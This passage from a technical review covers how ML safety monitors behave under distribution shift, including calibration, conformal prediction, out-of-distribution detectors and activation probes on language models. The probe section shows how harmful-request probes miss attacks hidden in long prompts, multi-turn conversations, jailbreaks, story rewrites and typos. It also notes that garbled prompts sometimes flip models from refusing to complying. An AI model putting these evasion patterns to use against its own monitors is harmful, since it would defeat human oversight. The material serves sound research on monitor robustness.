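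They measured calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped answers into bands by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. Each cell below gives the median error over the shifted test sets, then the error that the worst quarter of those sets exceeded. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose probabilities the system averages.

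| | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Larger photographs (ImageNet) | Online advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7%, 28.8% | 10.2%, 16.4% | 9.7%, 13.5% |
| With temperature scaling | 4.9%, 18.0% | 7.2%, 12.9% | 11.3%, 14.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7%, 11.0% | 3.2%, 5.3% | 10.0%, 14.1% |

Engineers choose the temperature using familiar data. This correction worked well on that data and under mild shift. Under stronger shift, much of the benefit disappeared, and on the advertising data the correction made calibration worse. Ensembles performed best under shift on photographs but did not help on the advertising data.

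The genetics test most closely matches the 90% rule. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix that included DNA from 60 classes they had never seen. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right, when at least 90% should have been. The exact figure depends on how much unfamiliar DNA is in the mix.

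*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses shifts that occur in practice, such as different X-ray scanners, different stains on tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places, because artificial blur differs from the changes a new hospital or camera brings. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks and compared five training methods and ten ways of correcting the confidence scores afterwards.

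For single models, the most effective correction was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the data used for setting the temperature, and to label them as equally likely to belong to every class. Only about one texture was needed for every ten familiar images. This crude form of temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed specifically for shift, but it often made calibration on familiar data worse. That is to be expected, because a single temperature applies to every input, so raising it to suit unfamiliar images also lowers confidence on familiar ones.

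Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. This improvement came from the pretraining rather than the size of the network. Using ensembles of three models improved calibration further, and combining pretraining with ensembling gave the best results overall.

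### Language models

Few outsiders know exactly what a language model's training data contain, so researchers usually vary the difficulty or subject of the questions instead of measuring shift directly. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to estimate the probability that each of their answers was correct. On average, the models were 88% confident but answered 79% of the questions correctly.

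Michael and colleagues controlled difficulty precisely by having the models predict a person's age at death from the person's sex and present age, and give the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. At 20 years, the models' average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. At one year, their average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Confidence fell by 46 points while the true probability fell by 82, so the models were too cautious on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones.

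For every 10 points that greater difficulty took off the best achievable accuracy, overconfidence grew by about 7 points in ordinary chat models but by less than 2 in models that reason at length before answering. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also found that the larger models in each generation were better calibrated. But one of the newest models in that test, Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was the worst calibrated.

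More recent models still differ widely in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Its average confidence was about 98, but about 82% of its answers were right. A rule that accepted answers with at least 90% confidence would have accepted almost all of them, and nearly one in five would have been wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard version of the test and mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the evidence it needed.

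A system can also compute a confidence score without asking the model for one, using the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer or how often repeated answers agree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) evaluated a method that learns from such agreement, calibrating it in some languages and testing it in others. The calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for word probabilities. A variant that predicted agreement from word probabilities did well on familiar data, but did worse than the uncorrected probabilities on new mathematics problems. Scores based on agreement are also too high when the model repeats the same mistake in every answer.

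Probes that read a model's internal activations sometimes give better estimates than its stated confidence, but *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that their advantage did not reliably carry over to new subjects.

### The guarantee of conformal prediction

Conformal prediction seems to avoid these problems because its mathematical guarantee holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. It replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the true one at least, say, 90% of the time. Statisticians call this rate "coverage", which is different from a monitor's coverage of hazards.

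Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled examples that the model did not see in training. For each, the engineer computes a misfit score, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the true class. The threshold is the 90th smallest of these scores. For a new input, the prediction set contains every class whose misfit score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new example is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, then its true misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however poor the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets.

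A system can use this as a monitor by acting only when the set contains a single class. But the guarantee applies to the average over all inputs, not to the inputs the system acts on. If 10% of all sets are wrong, and all of those are among the half that contain a single class, then 20% of the system's actions are wrong even though the guarantee holds.

Exchangeability fails when new examples tend to have larger misfit scores than the old ones. The true answer's score then exceeds the threshold more than one time in ten. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains this for the case where more of the data come from a harder group. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true answer for 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones. If one case in ten is hard, the sets contain the true answer 90% of the time overall. If half the cases are hard, this falls to 70%,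 even though the model and its performance on each group are unchanged.

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), the guarantee held on familiar images but failed when the images changed, and also when only the frequency of the diagnoses changed. A hospital that knows the new frequencies can restore the guarantee by reweighting its labelled examples to match them, but only if nothing else has changed.

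The size of the loss is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight underwent the same shift, but the drop in the share of prediction sets containing the true answer ranged from under 1% to over 70%. On the worst tasks, the models became more confident as they became wrong. Standard tests detected the shift on all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of which would fail badly.

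### Does confidence fall enough?

Models usually become less confident under shift, so a fixed threshold will reject more answers than before. But average confidence is a poor guide to how many errors the threshold catches. The average on a set of wrong answers might fall from 95% to 80%. If every answer now scores 80%, the 90% rule rejects them all. If four-fifths of them still score 95% and the rest score 20%, the rule accepts four-fifths of the errors.

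The fall in average confidence can still be useful. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) describes methods that use it to estimate accuracy on new data without labels. These methods must first learn how confidence and accuracy fall together, from examples of shifts similar to the one they will face.

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, tested a correction of this kind. They made increasingly pixelated copies of a set of labelled images and found the best temperature for each copy. For new data, they used the temperature from the copy whose average confidence was closest to that of the new data. On black-and-white sketches of familiar objects, this cut the calibration error from 22.3% to 10.7%, compared with 16.1% for ordinary temperature scaling.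 It didn't help on a collection of artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs, where the average error was 14.3% with the correction and 14.0% without it. Evidently, accuracy can differ between kinds of shift even when average confidence is the same.

The evidence on ranking is also mixed. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) found that confidence thresholds worked less well on shifted photographs for every model tested, but that the fall in accuracy explained most of the loss. The models made more errors, and the scores separated those errors from correct answers about as well as expected at the lower accuracy.

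In contrast, *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, which turn pictures into features, on satellite images with simulated clouds. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy was 15%, yet the confidence rule still accepted nearly every image, even though a person could see that the ground was hidden. When images were corrupted, the features of encoders pretrained on satellite images changed less than those of encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. This helps explain why the rule kept accepting images, since confidence cannot fall much if the features it depends on hardly change.

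The ranking of inputs by confidence probably holds up best when a shift makes the usual cues fainter but leaves the same inputs easy and hard. It is more likely to break down when the cues disappear and the network still processes inputs as if the cues were present.

### What recalibration and ensembles recover

Temperature scaling can make a fixed threshold work again if overconfidence is the only problem. With two classes and a gap of 3 between the raw scores, the confidence is 95%. A temperature of 2 halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 82%, so a rule that requires 90% confidence now rejects the answer. But scaling never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence when there are two classes, and it rarely does when there are more. If wrong answers already have as much confidence as right ones, it lowers both. Rabanser and Papernot show that corrections of this type therefore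 do little to improve ranking.

Averaging the predictions of several networks, called an ensemble, can change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose three networks each have 96% confidence in their answers to a question with two options. If they agree, the average is 96%. If one disagrees, the average for the majority answer is only 65%, and a rule that rejects low-confidence answers would reject it. When separately trained networks make different mistakes, averaging therefore lowers the confidence of wrong answers, even though each network is overconfident. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit, and that doubling the width of a single network did not have the same effect.

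If all three networks make the same mistake, however, the average stays at 96%. An ensemble is a form of N-version programming, and its members can share errors just as separately written programs can. In Lehmann and colleagues' satellite tests, ensembles could not make up for the loss of calibration under shift. The researchers kept each encoder fixed and trained only the small classifier on top of it. The members of an ensemble built on one encoder all use the same features, so they are unlikely to disagree when those features are misleading.

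## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

In Lehmann and colleagues' satellite tests, the confidence rule accepted pictures in which cloud hid the ground. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a monitor that flags inputs unlike the model's training data, is meant to reject such pictures however confident the classifier is.

### How to build a detector

Engineers usually build an OOD detector in three steps:

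1. They choose a score for how unusual an input is. The score may be a distance between the new input's features and those of the training data, or an estimate of density, which is how common inputs like this one are in the training data.
2. They compute the score for familiar inputs that the model did not see in training, and set a threshold that, say, 95% of them fall below.
3. In use, the detector rejects every input whose score is above the threshold.

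Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, take the Mahalanobis distance as a typical score. It needs the average feature values μ(c) of each class c, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. An input with features e has the score

s = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (e − μ(c)) Σ⁻¹ (e − μ(c))ᵀ.

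Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in features that normally vary little. Suppose there is one class and two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. An input that is 4 away from the average in the first feature scores 16, but one that is 4 away in the second scores only 1. If the features are normally distributed, 95% of familiar inputs score below 6, so a detector with that threshold rejects the first input and accepts the second.

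The engineer chooses the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, but has no unfamiliar inputs at that point and so can't set the share of them that the detector will catch.

### Blind spots in the features

A classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, which may not separate them from anything else. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The overlap that would lead the network to call a dog a cat also makes the dog hard for the detector to distinguish from an ordinary cat, so the network and its monitor fail for the same reason.

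Detectors that use the classifier's outputs instead of its features have the same problem. They cannot detect an unfamiliar input if the classifier gives a confident answer (*CORE*, 2026).

Sometimes the features contain the necessary information, but the detector gives it too little weight. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But they needed examples of the foreign images to find those directions, and the best directions for one kind of foreign image worsened detection of other kinds. Detection improved only slowly as networks got larger. With the largest network tested, even a classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and foreign images had an AUROC below 0.95 on the hardest comparison.

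*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. It held out groups of materials, such as nitrides or cubic crystals, and checked whether the detectors recognised them as unfamiliar. Across 264 combinations of task, network and group, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on labelled examples averaged only 0.543, although it separated the groups almost perfectly in a few cases. A better detector could help in those few cases, but in most of the others the network's features contained little information that any detector could use.

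### Density models that prefer foreign images

A separate density model avoids the classifier's features, but it can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes an exact density for any image, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. When they tested it on photographs of house numbers, it generally gave them higher densities than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension, compared with 3.464 for the animals and vehicles, and a lower score means a higher density.

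Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical familiar photograph. A detector that rejected low-density images would reject the familiar photographs first. The same thing happened when the researchers trained Glow on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits, and when they used two other types of generative model. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not give the photographs of animals and vehicles a higher density.

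The house-number images have a higher density because their average pixel values are roughly the same as those of the photographs, but they vary less around them. If the training data were single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density would be highest at 0, where it is 0.40, and the training data would have an average density of 0.28. Foreign data that all lie very close to 0 would have a density near 0.40. With thousands of pixels, an image in which every pixel is close to the average would be very unusual, but its density would still be high. Nalisnick and colleagues found that making images greyer raised their density, and that images of a single colour had the highest density of all. Fog also lowers contrast, so such a detector might become less likely to raise an alarm in fog, although they did not test this.

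A more accurate density model is not necessarily a better detector. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a density model fit its training data less well, its detection of foreign images steadily improved. Deciding whether an input is foreign requires comparing its density in the training data with its density in the foreign data, and a model of the training data estimates only the first.

### Does unfamiliarity predict failure?

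Even a detector that recognizes every unfamiliar input is useful for safety only if the model tends to fail on those inputs and succeed on familiar ones. The usual argument is that a model works on inputs like its training data and fails on unfamiliar ones, so a monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs will reject the failures and little else. Such a monitor misses any failures on familiar inputs and raises false alarms on unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly.

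Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested both halves of the argument in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by simulating a perfect detector. They knew which images came from the familiar data and which were foreign, altered or deliberately misleading, so they could reject exactly the unfamiliar ones. They did this for two types of network, each with 27 sets of unfamiliar images, for a total of 54 scenarios.

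When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It raised no false alarms, because the network has no correct label for a new kind of object. The detector caught a smaller share of errors on images that the researchers had brightened, blurred or pixelated, and on images altered to deceive the network. It also rejected many correct answers on these images.

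The 93% figure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 7% of familiar images and on all images of unknown objects, and a perfect detector rejects every image of an unknown object. If half of the images show unknown objects, the detector catches 93% of the errors. If only one in a hundred does, it catches 13%, because most of the errors are on familiar images. Test sets with many images of unknown objects can make a detector look much more protective than it would be in ordinary use.

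A model can also start to fail without any change in its inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) compared methods for noticing that a model's accuracy has dropped. When the inputs visibly changed, every method had an AUROC of at least 0.98. When only the right answers changed, every method that used only the inputs fell to exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

Unfamiliarity also does not always cause errors. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the networks made larger errors on the unfamiliar materials in only 153 of the 264 cases. Within those 153, detectors based on distance or density did better where the increase in error was larger, which is the opposite of coupled failure. But most of these detectors still performed close to chance, and an engineer can measure the increase in error only after learning the right answers.

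Other studies found little connection between how harmful a shift is and how easy it is to detect. *CURE-OOD* (2026) examined 16 combinations of task and shift in models that predict patients' survival. For one detector, the correlation between the loss of accuracy and the quality of detection was 0.26, and the rank correlation was 0.05. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) studied models that classify computer code and found that every detector had an AUROC below 0.59 under one shift that substantially reduced performance.

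Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects the network's wrong answers, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. This criterion can change which monitor looks best. Of the six monitors they compared, Outside-the-Box clearly caught the most errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. This monitor accepts an input only if its features fall inside boxes drawn around those of the training data. Drawing the boxes without the images that the network had misclassified raised the average share of errors that a simple version caught from 75% to 77%, and 68% of its alarms were still correct.

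### Monitoring safety directly in novel conditions

A system can also stay safe on unfamiliar inputs, because small errors don't always matter. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the new conditions, the cart and pole moved very differently than in training but the pole stayed up, so an out-of-distribution detector would have raised many false alarms. The network coped, on average, with changes in mass, but did worse under stronger gravity and at some pole lengths.

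Lin and colleagues instead built a monitor that predicts whether the system is about to become unsafe. For a simulated car, it works as follows:

1. It uses the car's last five recorded states to predict the next five.
2. It finds the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle and subtracts the required minimum, which gives a safety margin.
3. It raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance C for prediction error.
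4. It compares earlier predictions with what actually happened, and increases C if the errors exceed it too often.

The last step is adaptive conformal prediction. The monitor sets C so that a share δ(t) of past prediction errors would exceed it, and updates that share with

δ(t+1) = δ(t) + γ(δ − e(t)),

where e(t) is 1 if the latest error exceeded C and 0 otherwise. With a target δ of 10% and γ = 0.005, δ(t) falls by 0.0045 after each excess and rises by 0.0005 otherwise, so it settles when one error in ten exceeds C. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this doesn't require new data to resemble the old. But the guarantee is an average over time, which allows the excesses to cluster at the most dangerous moments. In the tests, the measured rates dropped suddenly in places that were hard to drive through, such as sharp corners.

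When the car lost five of its 21 laser distance readings, a monitor without the allowance caught 48% of the coming collisions. The adaptive allowance raised this to 56%, and retraining the predictor on data from the new conditions raised it to 94%. The share of correct alarms fell from 100% to 76%. In a second simulation, with five other cars on the track instead of one, the full method raised the share of collisions caught from 82% to 98%, while the share of correct alarms fell from 71% to 59%.

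These results show that a monitor can work well in conditions that neither it nor the controller encountered in its original training. However, the monitor always received the exact positions of the car and the obstacles, so the faulty laser readings misled only the controller. The tests therefore exclude a sensor fault that misleads both, which is the common cause of failure that would matter most in a real car.

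### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

A monitor that rejects everything has perfect coverage and is useless. To measure both sides, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three quantities, each averaged over the situations the system may meet:

- **Safety gain** is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it.
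- **Residual hazard** is the safety the system would have with a perfect model minus its safety with the monitor.
- **Availability cost** is the progress the system makes on its task without the monitor minus its progress with it.

If the monitor judges one image at a time and all errors are equally harmful, these become simple shares of all images. The safety gain is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor rejects the answer, and the residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor accepts it. The availability cost is the share on which the model is right but the monitor rejects the answer. The first two add up to the model's error rate, so

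coverage = safety gain / (safety gain + residual hazard).

Counting a monitor's results by image can be misleading. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian steps in front of a car whose camera images are often distorted. Counted by image, the safety gain was 0.187 and the residual hazard 0.060, which gives a coverage of 76%, and the availability cost was 0.065. Counted by accident, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents, and the availability cost was 0.80. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one false alarm could leave most of a journey uncompleted.

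A false alarm can also be dangerous. In the researchers' tests of a drone making an emergency landing, the monitor sometimes rejected safe landing sites when no other safe site was available. An alarm is worth raising only while some action can still help, as *RESCUE* (2026) argues for robots.

### A test on aircraft landing images

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images, meaning it missed the runway, placed it inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there.

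They compared three kinds of monitor:

- The **position monitor** checks whether the aircraft is within the range of positions and angles for which the engineers designed the system. It uses separate flight data, not the image. The researchers call this operational design domain (ODD) monitoring.
- The **image monitor** is an OOD detector. It measures an image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the image is), and rejects the image if any of the four is extreme by the standards of the training images.
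- The **output monitor** compares the raw scores behind each runway the network reports with the scores of its correct detections in training. It resembles Outside-the-Box, and is an example of out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitoring.

The table gives the results on the ordinary test images. The last two columns follow from the researchers' figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Coverage | Share of right answers rejected |
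|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| Output | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| Position and image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 37% | 34% |
| Position and output | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 37% | 25% |
| Image and output | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 35% | 25% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

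Of the three monitors, only the output monitor clearly singled out errors. The image monitor rejected 20% of the wrong answers and 19% of the right ones, so it was hardly better than chance on these images, and the position monitor was only slightly better. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. The combined coverage of 48% is also close to the 51% expected if the monitors' misses were independent. But monitors that rejected images at random would add up in the same way.

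The researchers then damaged all the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. They left the flight data unchanged, so they did not test the position monitor, which could not detect the damage. Each cell below gives the percentages for mild, medium and strong damage.

| Damage | Network wrong | Coverage, image monitor | Right answers the image monitor rejects | Coverage, output monitor | Coverage, both |
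|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28, 45, 61 | 85, 99, 100 | 80, 98, 100 | 23, 28, 34 | 88, 99, 100 |
| Defocus blur | 25, 42, 62 | 30, 100, 100 | 35, 100, 100 | 22, 22, 21 | 43, 100, 100 |
| Fog | 24, 26, 29 | 37, 76, 96 | 41, 79, 94 | 21, 22, 27 | 48, 81, 97 |
| Frosted blur | 27, 39, 41 | 19, 16, 70 | 20, 22, 73 | 18, 16, 20 | 33, 29, 75 |
| Noise | 32, 60, 82 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 | 12, 6, 6 | 100, 100, 100 |

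Most of these results for the image monitor are evidence against coupled failure. As brightness, defocus blur and fog became more severe, the network made more errors and the monitor caught a larger share of them. If the 15 conditions were equally common, the network would be wrong on 41% of images and the monitor's average miss rate would be 25%. If these two rates were independent, 10.3% of images would have undetected errors, but the actual figure is 7.5%. The covariance between the error rate and the miss rate is therefore negative, which Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to assume in advance.

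The monitor achieved this by detecting damage to the images rather than errors by the network. In every condition, it rejected right and wrong answers at similar rates. Rejecting everything was sensible under strong noise, when the network was wrong on 82% of images, but under mild noise it meant discarding correct answers on 68% of images.

Image damage is more dangerous when it causes network errors without much changing the image's overall statistics. When frosted blur went from mild to medium, the network's error rate rose from 27% to 39%, while the image monitor's coverage fell from 19% to 16%. Undetected errors then made up 33% of all images, more than in any other condition, compared with none under strong noise.

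The output monitor did show coupled failure under noise. Its coverage fell from 12% to 6% as the network's error rate rose from 32% to 82%, and under strong noise it rejected 46% of the right answers but only 6% of the wrong ones. Dario and colleagues attribute the monitor's weakness on damaged images to its dependence on the network, since whatever disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too. A more specific plausible explanation is that noise makes the network report no runways, which leaves the monitor nothing to reject because it examines the runways that the network reports.

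## Probes that read a language model's activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output, to detect a property such as a harmful request. Dario and colleagues' monitor examines the output instead.

Probes add little computation because the model computes its activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its best probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation required to have a second language model check every prompt. Google now uses such probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

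### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them. This list, h, is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Engineers build a linear probe in five steps:

1. They collect examples and label each as hazardous or safe.
2. They run the examples through the model and record h at one layer, either at a single token (usually the last one of the prompt) or averaged over all tokens.
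3. They fit a list of weights w, so that the score w·h tends to be high for hazardous examples and low for safe ones. The score is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight.
4. They use other examples to choose a threshold b, such as the score that only 1% of safe examples exceed.
5. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when w·h is greater than b.

Geometrically, w is a direction. The probe measures how far h lies along it and ignores any movement at right angles to it.

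### How a harmless change can hide a hazard

If something moves the activation from h to h + δ, the score becomes w·h + w·δ. The probe misses a hazard it used to catch if w·δ lowers the score by more than the amount by which it had exceeded the threshold.

Suppose h has only two numbers, the first tracking how harmful a request is and the second how short the prompt is. If most of the harmful training examples were short, fitting might give w = (0.8, 0.6), with a threshold of 2. A short harmful request at (2, 2) scores 2.8 and sets off the alarm. The same request inside a long document might lie at (2, 0) and score 1.6, so the probe misses it even though the first number is still 2.

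Real probes learn such shortcuts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that early probes for true statements failed on simple negations, which suggests they had learned features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

A change can also rotate the activations. Suppose hazardous and safe cases lie four standard deviations apart along the best direction, with the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. If that direction turns by 35° but the probe doesn't, the separation along the probe shrinks to 4 × cos 35°, or 3.3 standard deviations. The AUROC barely changes, from 0.998 to 0.990. But if the threshold lets through 99% of safe cases and their scores don't change, the share of hazardous cases the probe catches falls from 95% to 83%.

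In all of these examples, the probe gets worse, but the model may behave as well as before. If the probe misses a harmful request and the model refuses it, only the probe has failed. Many probe studies label only the prompts, not the model's responses, so they cannot show whether both failed.

### Long prompts and many-turn conversations

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained short prompts and many-turn conversations but no long prompts. The researchers made the long test prompts by inserting harmful requests into large collections of code. The many-turn conversations began harmlessly and became openly malicious. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each monitor missed. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training.

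| Monitor | Short attacks | Long prompts | Many-turn conversations | Known jailbreaks | Disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a checker | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages across all the tokens. A 1,000-token request is about 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the request still gets too little when there are so many harmless tokens. The rolling-window version calculates a weighted average for every ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest one. This fixed most of the problem without any long training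 examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

Using the highest score can cause more false alarms on longer prompts, because they have more places where a harmless passage can score highly by chance. One probe of this general type caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The rolling-window probe in the table flagged 1.2%.

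The results for long prompts show that a probe can fail on unfamiliar inputs. They don't show that it fails when the model does, because the researchers labelled requests as harmful whether or not Gemini would have complied. Only the disguised attacks come closer to testing this. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as stories, and an automated check confirmed that the model's responses to them were harmful. The rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of these attacks, about five times its miss rate on the undisguised ones. A story that gets a harmful request past the model's safety training may well get it past a probe that reads the same model's activations, but establishing that would also require the miss rate on disguised attacks that the model refused.

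### Ordinary typing errors

Typing errors change the input much less. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones, using 168,440 examples from 29 collections. They then made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key or leaving out the final full stop.

Typos lowered the AUROC of a linear probe on the last token only from 0.998 to 0.993, but they lowered its coverage at a 1% false-alarm rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. A typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43–56° on average, more than the 35° that typically separated two different prompts at the last token. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so typos near the end of the prompt affected the probe most.

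The researchers also tested heavy typos, which changed a letter in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage each probe lost at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Probe | Light typos | Heavy typos |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
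| Highest scores, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

David and colleagues also checked how the typos affected three models' responses. Light typos usually left the substance of a response unchanged. For example, Llama refused to write a phishing email with or without them. Heavy typos changed more responses. When asked for the first step in breaking into the Pentagon, Llama refused the clean prompt but answered the garbled one with general information about the building's security. Across light and heavy typos, the models switched between refusal and compliance on 27 of 294 malicious prompts. Fifteen of those switches were to compliance, mostly under heavy typos.

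Four of the five probes showed what looks like coupling: they lost more coverage under heavy typos, when the model also became less safe. The last-token probe showed the reverse, losing more coverage under light typos, when the model mostly behaved as before. Even for the four, the comparison uses group averages, so it does not show that the probes missed the same prompts on which the model behaved less safely.

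The last-token probe was easy to repair. The researchers added a fixed, neutral passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message, retrained the probe to read the end of that passage, and discarded the passage before the model replied. The retrained probe's coverage was 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on prompts with light typos. Unfamiliar data reduced coverage far more than typos did. Even without typos, the original type of probe averaged 38.9% coverage across seven collections when each was held out of training.

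### Updated models

Developers also change the model itself, often without retraining its probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and updated the models in up to twelve ways. The four targets were harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests mixed with safe ones that resemble them. Using six layers and five training samples for each probe produced 2,520 tests.

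Some of the updates quantized the model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. The others fine-tuned it, which trains it further on new data. Duan fine-tuned the model using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
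| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 1,440 | −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.06 | 54% | 14% |

The probes for personal information were the most fragile. Across all updates, 57% of them lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests with safe lookalikes. AUROC again understated the damage. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but median coverage at a false-alarm rate of 1% fell by 12 percentage points.

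The information the probes needed was usually still there. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models.
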